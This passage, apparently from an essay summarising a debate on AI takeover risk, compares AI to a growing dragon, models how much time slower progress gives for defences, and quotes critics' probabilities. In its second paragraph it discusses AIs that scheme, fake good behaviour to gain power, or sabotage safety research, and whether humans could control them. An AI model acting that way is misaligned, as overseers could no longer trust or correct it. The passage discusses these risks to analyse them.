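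Another defender compared AI to a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn down its owners' city. However long it takes to grow up, its owners can practise only on a smaller dragon, so slower growth doesn't remove the problem of the first critical try. But slower AI progress does give people time to build better defences as well as to train the AI. In the growth model, the rest of the world's defences would become 64 times as strong in three years, even if they always ran on year-old AI. That could make a big difference unless the later systems grew faster still.

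The critics' hopes also depend on whether the human-level AIs are trustworthy. If those AIs are already scheming, people may spend the extra years relying on safety research that the AIs have sabotaged. One critic gave a 60% chance that AIs won't fake good behaviour to gain power until somewhat after they surpass the top human experts at nearly everything. The same critic gave about a 35% chance that this will be true and that people will also have enough time at that level and successfully hand over safety research to AIs. The first critic accepted that human-level AIs could be misaligned but thought people could probably control them, which would be much harder with a superintelligence.
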